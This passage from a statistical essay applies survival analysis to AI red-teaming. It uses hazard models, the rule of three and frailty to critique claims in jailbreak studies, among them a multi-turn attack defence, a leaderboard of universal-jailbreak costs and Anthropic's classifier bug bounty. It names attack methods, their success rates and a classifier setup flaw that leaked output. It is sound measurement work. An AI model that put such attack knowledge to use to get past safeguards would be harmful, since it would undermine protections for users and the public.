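Here 20.48 is the 97.5% point with ten degrees of freedom, and 2.18 is the 2.5% point with eight. Textbooks differ on the adjustment. Quanterion's *Confidence Bounds on the Mean Time Between Failure (MTBF)* cites a comparison of seven methods for time-limited tests, including one that omits the extra two degrees of freedom. Omitting them would raise the lower limit from 21 hours to 24, so testers should state which method they used.

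The number of attackers appears nowhere in these formulas. Suppose 80 attackers spend 2,120 hours and also produce four breaks. The estimate is 530 hours with an interval from 207 to 1,945, so the upper limit is still 9.4 times the lower one. Only more breaks make the interval narrower in proportion to the estimate:

| Breaks | Lower limit ÷ estimate | Upper limit ÷ estimate | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
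| 1 | 0.18 | 39.5 | 220 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Strong systems are the hardest to measure because they take so long to break. With no breaks, the estimate would require dividing by zero, and there is no upper limit on time-to-break.

The limits for the mean also give limits for any other point on the curve. Under this model, 10% of attackers succeed within 5.6 hours, with an interval from 2.2 to 20 hours. The interval for the median is 14 to 135 hours, compared with 4 hours to infinity from the beta product method. The extra precision comes from assuming a constant hazard, so it isn't justified if the analyst doubts that assumption.

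### The same estimator as a cost per success

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, divide exposure by breaks, though they don't use the language of survival analysis. They trained a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to weigh the innocent and hostile readings of a conversation before each answer, then ran seven automated multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful requests. Their "cost per successful jailbreak" is the average effort per request divided by the success rate, which equals total effort divided by total successes. Dividing this figure by the same figure for the model without the defence gives a multiplier, the Defense Robustness Index.

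The multiplier ranged from 3.1 for the AMA attack to 122 for ICON, which reformulates a request up to six times. With the defence, ICON's success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, or from 104 successes to 2. The published figures imply about 3 reformulations per success without the defence and about 360 with it. One more success would have lowered the multiplier to about 81, and one fewer would have doubled it. Even if the number of reformulations per success without the defence were known exactly, the multiplier's chi-square interval, based on two successes, would run from about 34 to 1,000. AMA's multiplier is the smallest but one of the better supported, with 23 successes and an interval of about 2.1 to 4.9 on the same basis.

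Miah and colleagues measure effort in reformulations for ICON, turns of conversation for two attacks, whole attempts for two more, and rounds of an automated search for the rest. Because the units differ, comparing raw totals across attacks is meaningless. For the two attacks measured in turns, all three conversations about a request continue even if one has already succeeded, so the total includes turns taken after the break. An attacker who stopped at the first success would use fewer turns, and the reduction would be largest against the undefended model, where successes are frequent. The multipliers of 6.4 and 5.2 for these attacks are therefore probably too low for such an attacker.

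The trials are not independent either, since ICON's later reformulations respond to earlier failures, and some requests are harder than others. An attacker who tries at most six reformulations per request before moving to another request would still need about 360 reformulations per success in the long run, whether or not the hazard is constant. An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request can expect to need the same number only if the hazard is constant and all requests are equally hard. Similarly, attackers in the eight-attacker example spent 53 hours per break when they had at most 40 hours each. That figure is the mean time-to-break of a persistent attacker only if the model is right.

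### A hazard that can rise or fall

The Weibull model relaxes the constant hazard by adding a second number:

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k)

The scale η stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape *k* determines how the hazard changes as effort grows. The hazard falls when *k* is below 1, stays constant when *k* is 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Like the constant-hazard model, the Weibull gives a smooth curve that continues past the end of the test.

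A parametric model can also give intervals where Kaplan-Meier can't. *Cancer patient survival can be parametrized to improve trial precision* reports on random groups of 20 to 100 patients drawn from large trials. For 20% to 40% of the trial arms, the estimate of overall survival at 12 months was uninformative without a model because too few patients had died, but a Weibull curve made an interval possible.

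In the eight-attacker example, the best fit has *k* = 1.1 and η = 50 hours, which is close to a constant hazard. But the 95% interval for *k* runs from about 0.4 to 2.4. At the lower end, 13% of attackers succeed within the first hour, and 31% still haven't succeeded after 200 hours. At the upper end, about one attacker in 7,000 succeeds in the first hour, and nearly all succeed within 200 hours. Four breaks are too few to distinguish between these two systems, although a defender would treat them very differently.

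Estimating the shape takes more data than estimating the scale because the shape depends on how the breaks are spread out, and a few early and late breaks are weak evidence of whether the rate changed. *Frequentist and Bayesian Predictive Inference for the Log-Logistic Distribution* simulates a related model with a shape and a scale, using 75 items per test. Raising the number of observed failures from 30 to 60 cut the typical error in the shape by about 40% and the error in the scale by about 20%. A red team with four breaks has far less data than that, so it would do better to report the constant-hazard estimate and show how the answer changes for a few values of *k*, chosen from evidence about other systems.

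### An average that stops at the limit

Between the full curve and a model that extends beyond the data there is a modest alternative, the *restricted mean*. This is the average effort that attackers spend before a break or a chosen limit, whichever comes first, and it equals the area under the survival function up to that limit. For a limit of 40 hours, the Kaplan-Meier curve gives

4 × 1 + 7 × 0.875 + 8 × 0.75 + 14 × 0.625 + 7 × 0.469 = 28.2 hours

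The constant-hazard model gives 28.1 hours. The two methods agree on this quantity because it depends only on the first 40 hours. However, it can never exceed the limit, and lowering the limit from 40 to 30 hours reduces it to 23 hours.

Talokar's group proposed a score for AI agents that measures the area above the survival function instead of the area below it. Let Dis(s) = 1 − S(s) be the probability of a break within *s* strategies. Their *restricted mean jailbreak discovery* is Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10), so a higher score means a weaker agent. The unit of time is one strategy, a plan for extracting the harmful task in stages over at most ten turns of conversation. Strategies can differ in length, so the attacker may have used different numbers of turns on two agents with equal scores.

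Talokar and colleagues tested five models in English. Attacks succeeded within ten strategies about 85% of the time against Qwen3-Next, the highest rate, and about 29% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest. Each model faced 176 prompts, made up of four versions of each of 44 harmful tasks. An agent that resists one version will probably resist the others, so the prompts amount to fewer than 176 independent trials. The published margins of error seem to be calculated as if the prompts were independent. For GPT-5.1, the success rate on the 88 prompts without hints about tools is 49.8%, give or take 10.2 points, which is about the margin 88 independent trials would give. If the two versions of each task in this set always had the same outcome, the margin would be nearly 15 points.

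The comparison between languages accounts for differences between tasks more carefully. It uses a Cox model, which estimates the ratio of two hazards without specifying how either one changes over time, and it compares languages only within the same task, so differences in task difficulty cancel out. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard per strategy in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08 times the hazard in English. Five of the 18 combinations of model and language had intervals that excluded equal hazards, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

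A restricted mean can also hide large differences between strong systems. In a separate test, Miah's group used an attack with single prompts and up to ten attempts per request. The TRACE defence raised the average number of attempts on Qwen3-8B from 3.4 to 9.2, 2.7 times as many. Requests that never succeeded seem to count as ten attempts, which would make this a restricted mean with a ceiling of ten. The success rate fell from 95.8% to 16.7%, so attempts per success rose from 3.5 to 55, more than 15 times as many. The defence would look much less effective to a buyer who saw only the restricted mean. But a buyer who saw only attempts per success would be relying on attempts beyond the tenth, which nobody made on any request.

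## What can be claimed when no attempt succeeds

In the no-break variant of the example, all eight attackers work for 40 hours and none succeeds. Exposure divided by breaks is now undefined, because it is 320 hours divided by zero. The 320 hours are still evidence, because a weak system would probably have broken in that time. An analyst can calculate how weak a system could be and still have a 5% chance of surviving the test. With 95% confidence, the real system is at least that strong.

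### Two limits from the same eight attempts

Under the constant-hazard model, the chance of no break in 320 hours is e^(−320λ), where λ is the hazard. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest hazard that the data allow:

λ = −ln(0.05) / 320 = 3.0 / 320 = 0.0094 breaks per hour

The mean time-to-break is 1/λ, so it is at least 320/3.0, or about 107 hours.

The other calculation ignores hours and counts attackers. If a share *p* of the population would succeed within 40 hours, the chance that eight attackers all fail is (1 − p)^8. Setting this to 0.05 gives

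p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

Up to 31% of fresh attackers might therefore succeed within 40 hours.

A mean of at least 107 hours sounds more reassuring than a 31% chance of a break, but the two limits agree at 40 hours. Under the constant-hazard model, a system with a mean of 107 hours breaks within 40 hours 31% of the time. They differ only for other amounts of effort:

| Quantity, with 95% confidence | Constant hazard | Counting attackers |
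|---|---|---|
| Share who succeed within 10 hours | at most 9% | at most 31% |
| Share who succeed within 40 hours | at most 31% | at most 31% |
| Share who succeed within 100 hours | at most 61% | no limit |
| Mean time-to-break | at least 107 hours | at least 27.5 hours |

The right-hand column allows for populations that the constant-hazard model excludes. For example, 31% of attackers might know a trick that works in the first hour, while everyone else would succeed just after hour 40. Eight attackers from that population would all fail within 40 hours 5% of the time, and the mean time-to-break would be about 28 hours. The first limit is stronger only because it is calculated on the assumption that no such population exists.

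How the hours are divided among attackers also matters when the analyst counts attackers. If 320 attackers had each worked for one hour, at most 0.9% of fresh attackers would succeed within an hour, but the result would set no limit on success in the second hour. If one attacker had worked for 320 hours, up to 95% of attackers might succeed within that time. The constant-hazard model gives 107 hours in both cases.

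These limits put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The intervals in the previous section put 2.5% on each side, which here would give a mean of at least 87 hours and a share of at most 37%. Testers should state which convention they used, since the choice changes the limit on the mean by 20 hours.

### The rule of three

The 3.0 in the first calculation is −ln(0.05), rounded from 2.996. It gives the *rule of three*: after *n* independent trials without a success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. This approximation works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when *p* is small. For 1,000 trials, the rule and the exact formula both give 0.3%. For eight trials, the rule gives 37.5% instead of 31%, so the exact formula is better with only a handful of attackers.

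The 3.0 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 2.3 for 90%. A single break raises it to 4.7 at 95% confidence. If one of the eight attackers had succeeded in the last hour and the judge had missed it, the correct limit on the mean would be about 67 hours instead of 107. A claim based on zero breaks therefore needs a careful check for missed breaks.

### Why there is no upper limit

A system with a mean time-to-break of 1,000 hours would get through 320 hours without a break 73% of the time. With a mean of 10,000 hours it would do so 97% of the time, and an unbreakable system always would. The eight attempts can't distinguish between these systems. Longer testing without a success raises the lower limit on the mean time-to-break but never gives an upper limit.

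The value of λ that makes the data most probable is zero, which corresponds to a system that never breaks. Zero is not a usable estimate, because a test of a system that one attacker breaks in an hour would also give zero if it stopped after 59 minutes. The 95% is not the probability that the mean time to break exceeds 107 hours, because that probability would also depend on how strong the analyst thought the system was before the test.

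### Four models on one leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, compares models that broke often with models that did not break at all. The table shows how many of the 1,000 random and 500 expert patterns that Timm and colleagues tried were universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 expert | Spending per random find | Cost to one attacker, by domain |
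|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 figures are total spending divided by the number of finds, which is exposure divided by breaks, with exposure measured in dollars. They imply the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chi-square limits from the previous section would put the cost per find at $45 to $75 for Grok and $176 to $469 for Gemini.

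The last column comes from a more elaborate formula for an attacker who wants one universal jailbreak in one domain. The two methods can give very different costs for the same model. For Grok in cybersecurity, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $24, while the formula gives $206.

The leaderboard's headline comparison mixes the two methods, setting $58 from the first against $14,200 from the second. This makes the strongest models look at least 245 times as expensive to break as Grok. Within the last column, excluding biology, the ratio is between 69 and 139 for Grok and between 24 and 46 for Gemini.

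The ranking is secure for these attacks. If universal jailbreaks had been as common on Claude Fable 5 as on Gemini, the chance of finding none among 1,000 random patterns would have been about one in 80 million. The biology entries need more caution because the automated judge missed the most successes in that domain.

### Rebuilding the $14,200

The formula in the report's Appendix B multiplies four quantities:

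cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N/W × D

The first, *c*, is the price of one request. The bracket is the average number of requests per pattern. Every pattern gets eight requests in the first screen, and the share *s* that survive it get another 95 to reach the 103 needed for confirmation.

The attacker goes through *N/W* patterns on average before one passes both stages, where *N* is the number of patterns tested and *W* is the expected number that would pass. Timm and colleagues calculate *W* by turning each pattern's measured success rate into a probability of passing both stages and adding up the probabilities. A pattern that succeeded on half the requests or fewer counts as zero.

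Suppose *W* is 20 for a pool of 1,000 patterns and 10% of patterns survive the screen. The attacker then goes through 50 patterns on average, at 17.5 requests each, and makes 875 requests before any correction.

The last quantity, *D*, corrects for near-duplicates. Two patterns count as similar if they share many of their building blocks, ignoring blocks that every pattern contains. For ten equally successful patterns, *D* is 1 if they share no blocks, 5.5 if every pair overlaps by half, and 10 if all ten have the same blocks. In the last case, the formula counts the ten patterns as a single success and multiplies the estimated effort of the attack by ten.

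An attacker who draws patterns at random from this pool probably would not need that many more tries. If ten of 1,000 patterns work, the first success comes after about 91 tries on average, whether or not the ten resemble each other. Similarity matters more to an attacker who has to invent ideas, or to a developer who might block all ten patterns with one fix.

When no pattern succeeds, *W* falls to zero and the estimated cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues then replace *W* with 3.0, following the rule of three. If *N* is the 1,000 random patterns, this bound allows for one universal jailbreak in every 334. With no successes to compare, the near-duplicate correction becomes zero divided by zero, and the appendix doesn't give the value used in its place.

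The price is harder to reconstruct. Dividing $14,200 by 334 gives $42.50 per pattern. That is $5.30 per request if the attacker drops every pattern after eight requests, and 41 cents if every pattern gets all 103. The appendix gives no price per request, but the random search on Grok cost about $3,700 for at least 40,000 requests, or at most about 9 cents per request on average. Requests to other models may cost more, but $5.30 seems far too high.

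The ceiling therefore appears to include the full 103 requests for every pattern. Two other results support this. The ceiling is also $14,200 for an attacker who skips the screen and tests every pattern in full, and no other screening rule lowers it below $12,500. According to the formula, screening should greatly lower the ceiling on a model where almost every pattern fails immediately. With eight requests per pattern instead of 103, and everything else the same, the ceiling would be about $1,100.

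All four models also have the same $14,200 figure, although their prices differ. For Grok in biology, 334 full tests at 9 cents a request would cost about $3,100. Unless the undefined correction accounts for the difference, $14,200 is not a limit specific to Grok. It is safer to read the entry as "none found" than as a price.

### What a lucky attacker might pay

A note to the cost table says with 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k to find it". This would be too strong even if the price were right, because the calculation limits the average cost and individual attackers can be lucky. If 0.3% of patterns are universal, an attacker needs 333 tries on average, but the chance of success within 35 tries is

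1 − 0.997^35 = 10%

At $42.50 per pattern, one attacker in ten would spend less than about $1,500, and half less than about $9,800. The announcement is worded more carefully, saying that an attacker would "likely" need to spend more than $14,000 to find a jailbreak "in this way".

A limit on the share of patterns avoids both problems. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of the patterns that FAR.AI's toolkit assembles at random are universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5, and the same limit holds for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stating the limit this way requires neither a price nor a model of how an attacker works. It also sounds less comforting, because the building blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

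The limit is even looser for any one type of attack. The random patterns were spread evenly over 23 core strategies, or about 43 patterns each, so up to 7% of the patterns based on one strategy could be universal. The 500 expert patterns are further evidence of strength, but one person chose them, so they aren't a random sample and can't simply be added to the 1,000 random patterns.

None of these limits covers attacks that the toolkit can't produce. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which they say can be particularly effective against the strongest models but cost much more to run. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The clean results are slightly stronger because the first screen ran Claude Fable 5 and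 GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, and models are generally easier to jailbreak at lower levels.

The results also apply only to the versions tested. No universal jailbreaks were found in the same two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either, but each new model needs its own test. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, but in November 2026 its announcement still named the original four.

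Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had by then measured the chance that a single attempt would break some newer models. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't update FAR.AI's ceiling, because they don't measure monetary cost or the search for a universal jailbreak.

### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

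*Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier test in which human attackers found no universal jailbreak. They attacked a prototype that checked a language model's inputs and outputs with classifiers, separate programs that Anthropic had trained from its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to obtain answers to ten harmful questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

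No attacker succeeded, although some extracted harmful information. Under the paper's requirement that answers be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no attacker got qualifying answers to more than six of the ten questions.

The paper's best estimate of the exposure is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Under the constant-hazard model, the rule of three divides this estimate by 3.0 to give a lower bound of about 1,580 hours on the mean time-to-break. Using the lower end of the interval instead gives a bound of about 1,080 hours. The estimated hours and the rule of three each have a 5% chance of making this second bound too high, so it holds with at least 90% confidence.

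A limit based on the number of attackers depends on how many worked on the system, since someone who accepts an invitation and never starts adds no evidence. That number may be well below the 405 invited. If all 405 worked on the system, the upper limit on the share of similar attackers who would succeed with similar effort is 0.7%. If only 200 did, the limit is 1.5%.

One report did look like a universal jailbreak at first, but Anthropic traced it to a setup error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. The paper doesn't count this as a break because the classifiers had worked as intended. That is reasonable for a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker would not care which part failed. For the whole system, the count would arguably be one break, and the limit on the mean would fall from about 1,580 hours to about 1,000.

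The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Anthropic then trained improved classifiers from another of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and these raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the improved classifiers blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The 4,720 hours can't support a limit for this second system, because nobody attacked it during those hours.

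In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a later version, and this time a participant found a universal jailbreak. The two results would be compatible even if the system had not changed. If two equally long tests of the same system produce one break in total, and the hazard is constant, the break is as likely to come in the second test as in the first. For example, a mean time to break of 2,000 hours would be above the limit from the first test, and a second test of 4,720 hours would produce at least one break about 90% of the time.

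Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of further work on layered defences for the strongest results on their leaderboard, and describe the current safeguards as much more robust than earlier ones but still imperfect. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute's testers still broke every system they tried. Seven hours is far below the 1,080-hour limit from the first Anthropic test, but the models and attackers were different.

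## Whether the chance of a break stays constant as effort grows

Under the constant-hazard model, an attacker who has failed for 40 hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started. The estimate of 53 hours in the eight-attacker example and the lower limit of 107 hours in the no-break variant both depend on this assumption.

The constant-chance model fits ordinary software use better than it fits attacks. A program in ordinary use receives a long series of inputs, a few of which make it fail. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the time to the next failure is roughly exponential if the chance of failure doesn't drift over time and successive inputs are only weakly related. But an attacker's next attempt depends on how the last one went, and the mix of attacks changes as the work goes on.

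### Learning and running out of ideas

An attacker new to a system spends the first hours finding out how it behaves, and those hours are unlikely to produce a break. Later attacks can use what the early ones revealed, so learning makes the hazard rise.

The chance of a break per attempt usually falls as the attacker runs out of ideas. Suppose an attacker has three ideas, with chances of 20%, 10% and 5% of being the one that works, and there is a 65% chance that none of them does. The attacker tries the best one first. If it fails, the second has a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance of working. If that fails too, the third has a 5/70, or about 7%, chance. After that the attacker has nothing left to try. Each failure makes the remaining ideas slightly more likely to work, but not enough to offset their lower starting chances.

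The chance that the next attempt succeeds can rise with each failure if the attacker's list is certain to contain the answer. Someone guessing among 1,000 passwords without repeating any has a 1-in-1,000 chance on the first guess and a 1-in-500 chance after 500 failures, and the chance keeps rising until the password is found.

### Frailty

The pooled hazard of a group can fall even when no individual attacker's hazard changes. Suppose 20% of attackers average 10 hours to a break and the other 80% average 1,000 hours. Each attacker has a constant hazard, which is 0.1 breaks per hour in the fast group and 0.001 in the slow group. At the start, the pooled hazard is

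0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.021 breaks per hour

By hour 40, only 1.8% of the fast attackers are still without a break, compared with 96% of the slow ones. The pooled hazard is an average over the attackers who remain, and almost all of them are now slow:

| Hour | Still without a break | Fast attackers among them | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.021 |
| 10 | 87% | 8.5% | 0.0094 |
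| 20 | 81% | 3.3% | 0.0043 |
| 40 | 77% | 0.5% | 0.0015 |

Statisticians call this effect *frailty*. The name comes from medicine, where the frailest patients die first, so the survivors seem to have become hardier. In red-teaming, a system is like a frail patient when its attacker happens to be good at breaking it.

If testers gave 40 hours each to thousands of attackers from this population and divided total exposure by the number of breaks, they would estimate a mean time-to-break of about 146 hours, although the true mean is 802. A constant-hazard model with a mean of 146 hours is nearly right at 40 hours, where it predicts that 24% of attackers succeed and 23% actually do. It is less accurate at shorter and longer times. It predicts that the first 10% of attackers need 15 hours, when they need only 6.4, and that 49% succeed within 100 hours, when only 28% do. Testing more attackers for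 40 hours would not correct either error.

Frailty also affects how testers should spend extra time. An attacker from this population who has worked for 40 hours without success has a 4% chance of succeeding in the next 40 hours, while a new attacker has a 23% chance, so it is better to bring in a new one. If the hazard instead rises because attackers learn, it is better to keep the experienced one.

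Uncertainty about the system can produce the same falling curve. Littlewood and colleagues point out that nobody knows the rate in an exponential model exactly, so a prediction also has to average over the rates the analyst thinks possible. Suppose all attackers are equally able, but the system has a 20% chance of being weak, with a mean time to break of 10 hours, and an 80% chance of being strong, with a mean of 1,000 hours. For one attacker, the predicted hazard falls exactly as in the table. But after eight attackers have failed for 40 hours each, the system is almost certainly strong, and a ninth attacker starts with a hazard of 0.001 per hour. If instead the attackers differ, the ninth still has a 20% chance of being fast and starts at 0.021 per hour.

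### Students attacking a university network

In the 1990s, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden let students attack a working computer network to try to observe how an attacker's chances change with effort. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot experiment. The target was a network of 22 workstations and a shared file server, and its regular users kept using it during the experiment. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with ordinary accounts, who were not allowed to collaborate. They had to report every attack, every breach and any effort spent away from the system. The researchers promised a fixed payment to each student who followed the rules, whether or not they broke in.

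Of the 22 students who came to the briefing, 13 submitted at least one report. They filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports in seven weeks, almost half of them in the first days. This early cluster could reflect a falling hazard, or the students may have worked hardest at the beginning, since the reports were counted per day and not per hour of work.

The researchers set no end date at first, because they thought a deadline might change how the attackers behaved just before it. They announced one only after activity had dropped. Most red-team tests have a known limit, as in the eight-attacker example. Attackers in such a test might rush or gamble in the last few hours, and the hazard would then change for reasons unrelated to the system.

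Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attacker's work into three phases. Success is unlikely in the *learning phase*, considerably more likely in the *standard attack phase*, and unlikely again in the *innovative attack phase*, when attackers have to think of something new. *Security intrusion process* (1997), a related paper, attributes any breach in the learning phase to luck. About two-thirds of the methods used in the pilot experiment were standard ones, which the student attackers generally seemed to know already. Nine students tried the most common method, and all nine succeeded.

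Within the standard attack phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution. This supports a constant hazard in the middle of an attacker's work, but over a whole attempt the hazard would be low, then high, then low again. The hourly rates in the eight-attacker example also rise and then fall, but with only four breaks this is weak evidence of a pattern.

A time-to-break also includes the learning phase, which the times between later breaches leave out. Suppose each of the eight attackers needed three hours of learning, during which a break was impossible, and had a constant hazard afterwards. Removing those 24 hours leaves 188 hours of exposure, or 47 per break, so the estimated mean time-to-break is 3 + 47 = 50 hours instead of 53. The time by which 10% of attackers succeed changes more, from 5.6 hours to about 8. Ignoring the learning phase would therefore make the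 system look weaker in the early hours than it is.

The Chalmers data are also poorly suited to detecting frailty, because Olovsson and colleagues deliberately chose students with similar expertise to make the results easier to interpret. A red team that mixes specialists and beginners could have a falling pooled hazard even if each member's hazard were constant. Some students also reported two linked successes as a single breach while others reported them separately, which would change the times between breaches.

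### Intrusions on 260,000 computers

*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than the exponential did. The Pareto distribution was the better fit for the time to a computer's first intrusion. A log-normal hazard rises and then falls, while a Pareto hazard only falls.

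Frailty alone can produce a Pareto distribution. Suppose each computer has a constant hazard λ, and λ varies between computers according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, with shape *a* and rate *b*. Averaging the survival function e^(−λt) over all the computers gives

S(t) = (b / (b + t))^a

h(t) = a / (b + t)

This is a form of the Pareto distribution. Its hazard falls towards zero even though no computer becomes harder to break into. Holm's result therefore doesn't show that an individual computer's hazard changes.

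Holm also found that the time to the next intrusion tended to shorten as a computer accumulated intrusions. One intrusion could make the next easier, but frailty could also produce this pattern, since a computer that has already had five intrusions is probably one that attackers often target or can easily break into.

These times differ greatly from the working time of one attacker. They are calendar times, so they include periods when nobody was attacking. Successive intrusions on one computer may come from different attackers, each of whom may have failed on many other machines first. An undetected intrusion also makes two short gaps appear as one long one. The study is a good reason not to assume exponential times when analysing incident records, but it is much weaker evidence about how the hazard changes during a red-team attempt.

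### Language models under repeated pressure

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival models to conversations with nine language models. Each conversation began with one of 700 questions on academic subjects. If the model answered correctly, it received up to eight messages that questioned or contradicted its answer. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations without one after eight rounds were censored. The data covered 36,951 turns, far more than a few red-team attempts would supply.

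The comparison included Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic models. The log-logistic hazard can also rise and then fall. All three were *accelerated failure time* models, in which a factor such as the question's subject stretches or shrinks the whole time axis. The comparison set them against Cox models, which assume *proportional hazards*, so a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount in every round.

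Li and colleagues judged the predictions by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Averaged over the eight rounds, the score was 0.180 for the Weibull and log-normal models, 0.187 for the log-logistic and 0.344 for the basic Cox model. When they let each language model respond differently to changes in the conversation, the Weibull scored best, at 0.175, with the log-normal at 0.176. The Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic scores are too close to favour one shape of hazard over another. The comparison also had no constant-hazard model, so it can't show how much worse one would have done.

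The Cox result is doubtful. The basic Cox model scored 0.446 in the last two rounds, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% every time. A Cox model allows the overall hazard to take any value in each round, so even if none of its factors helped, it should at least match the average survival rate and score about 0.25 or better. The problem is probably in how the probabilities were calculated. The log-normal model's score of 0.000 in the eighth round is equally doubtful, because it would require almost perfect predictions.

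Separate tests of proportional hazards, the assumption that each factor's effect on the hazard stays the same from round to round, are more informative. The assumption failed for the difference in meaning between consecutive follow-up messages (p = 0.032 in the basic model), and most clearly for the terms that let each language model respond in its own way (p = 0.003). It held for message length. Li and colleagues conclude, in the February 2026 revision of their paper, that the risk of failure is not constant. That may well be true, but these tests don't establish it, because a factor's effect can change whether or not the underlying hazard does.

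Frailty can cause proportional hazards to fail even when the effect on each individual stays constant. In the two-group example, suppose a safeguard halves every attacker's hazard. The pooled hazard at the start also halves, from 0.021 to 0.010. But at hour 40 it is 0.0022 with the safeguard and 0.0015 without it, because the safeguard leaves more of the fast attackers still trying. Testers who compared only the hazards at hour 40 would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had made the system weaker.

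The results are also hard to interpret because the messages came from eight fixed templates, so the difference in meaning between two consecutive messages depends mostly on which templates they used. A sudden change of meaning raised the hazard sharply, but this may show only that some messages were more persuasive than others. A larger total of these differences over a conversation appeared to protect against failure. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model adapting, but only long conversations can build up a large total, so the effect may partly come from selecting survivors. Elsewhere they report that conversations in the top quarter by this total failed soonest, after a median of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

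An inconsistent answer is also not the same as a break. A model that gives up a correct answer about history when someone contradicts it may still refuse to help with a weapon. The study's messages were scripted, whereas a human attacker learns from failures and runs out of ideas. The study shows that survival models can be fitted to long conversations with AI models, but its hazards should not be used for a red-team test.

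### What the shape does to a claim

Since the evidence doesn't settle how the hazard changes, testers can instead check how much their claim depends on it. In the no-break variant, all eight attackers reach 40 hours. Under a Weibull model with shape *k* and scale η, the chance of this is e^(−8(40/η)^k). Setting it to 0.05 gives

(40/η)^k = 3.0 / 8 = 0.374

The survival function at 40 hours is e^(−0.374), or 0.69, whatever the value of *k*. The chance of a break by then is therefore at most 31%, the same limit that came from counting attackers. For any other time *t*, the limit depends on the shape:

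highest chance of a break by *t* = 1 − e^(−0.374 (t/40)^k)

The table gives the results for a falling hazard (*k* = 0.5), a constant one (*k* = 1) and a rising one (*k* = 2):

| Quantity, with 95% confidence | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who succeed within 10 hours | at most 17% | at most 9% | at most 2% |
| Share who succeed within 40 hours | at most 31% | at most 31% | at most 31% |
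| Share who succeed within 100 hours | at most 45% | at most 61% | at most 90% |
| Time by which 10% succeed | at least 3 hours | at least 11 hours | at least 21 hours |
| Mean time-to-break | at least 570 hours | at least 107 hours | at least 58 hours |

The most cautious shape depends on the claim. A falling hazard gives the weakest guarantee for the first 10 hours and the strongest for the mean, because it puts more of the breaks either very early or very late. The same eight attempts support a mean time-to-break of 570 hours with *k* = 0.5 but only 58 hours with *k* = 2, so a developer who wanted to advertise a long mean could choose *k* = 0.5. The data can't rule out either choice, because any shape fits a record of no breaks perfectly if the scale is large enough.

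If eight attackers are drawn from the two-group population, there is about a 13% chance that all of them reach 40 hours without a break. Testers who assumed a constant hazard would then state with 95% confidence that it takes at least 11 hours for 10% of attackers to succeed, when it actually takes 6.4 hours. Their claim that at most 31% of attackers succeed within 40 hours would still be correct, because the true share is 23%.

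The limit on the chance of a break by 40 hours is the same for any *k* because eight people each worked for that long. If one attacker had instead worked for all 320 hours without finding a break, the limit would depend on *k*. It would be 65% with *k* = 0.5, 31% with *k* = 1 and 5% with *k* = 2.

Testers who don't want to assume how the chance of a break changes with effort can still use the 31% limit for any time shorter than 40 hours, but they need more attackers to lower it. They need attackers who work for 100 hours to set a limit at 100 hours.

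## From the red team to the attackers a system will face

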